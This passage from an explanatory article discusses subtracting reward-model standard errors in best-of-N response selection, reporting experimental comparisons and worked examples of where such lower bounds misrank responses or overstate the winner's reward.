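Liu, Lu and Sun also added the lower bound to three other versions of best-of-N, which penalise short responses or departures from the original language model. Across all four versions and five values of N, adding the lower bound gave a higher score in 17 of 20 comparisons. It gave a lower score with a KL penalty at N = 60 and N = 128, and with a penalty based on Wasserstein distance, another measure of the difference between two distributions, at N = 20. The Wasserstein penalty had a much larger effect than the lower bound, raising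 the score at N = 128 from 244.3 to 342.5 without using the intervals. They give no standard errors for these scores, so some of the smaller differences could be chance.

This experiment tests the quality of the selection, not coverage. Eurus's scores are in the hundreds, while the trained model's rewards in the published examples are between about −0.1 and 1.4, so readers can't use these scores to check whether an interval contained the true reward.

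### What a lower bound can do at the wrong confidence level

Subtracting $k$ standard errors from each response's score can improve selection even if the resulting lower bound doesn't hold at its stated confidence level. If a developer tunes $k$ using human labels or a trusted judge, only the relative sizes of the standard errors need to be right. If all the standard errors are equal, the subtraction doesn't change which response is selected, because it lowers every score by the same amount.

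In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then penalise responses on which this network makes large errors. The penalty has no confidence level. They tested it on problems with known answers, so they didn't need a second reward model to judge the responses. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when choosing among 512 responses.

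| Problems | Reward only | Reward minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward worked best. The penalty therefore seems to have helped mainly by avoiding unusual responses, such as those that ignored the required answer format, rather than by measuring the error in each reward. Predicting a random network's features instead of the reward model's helped much less. On GSM8K, it reached at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's features.

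Lower bounds can still rank responses wrongly when the omitted error varies between them. Suppose two responses have estimated rewards of 1.1 and 1.0, fixed-feature variances of 0.08 and 0.10, and true variances of 0.17 and 0.11. The fixed-feature 95% lower bounds are 0.55 and 0.38, so the first response ranks higher, but the correct bounds are 0.29 and 0.35, so the second should. No choice of $k$ corrects the fixed-feature ranking, because a larger $k$ only increases the first response's lead.

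The winner's lower bound is also not a safe minimum for its reward. Suppose 128 responses are equally good and have equal standard errors and independent estimation errors. The pessimistic rule then picks the same winner as ordinary best-of-N, and the lower end of that winner's 95% interval is above its true reward 96% of the time.
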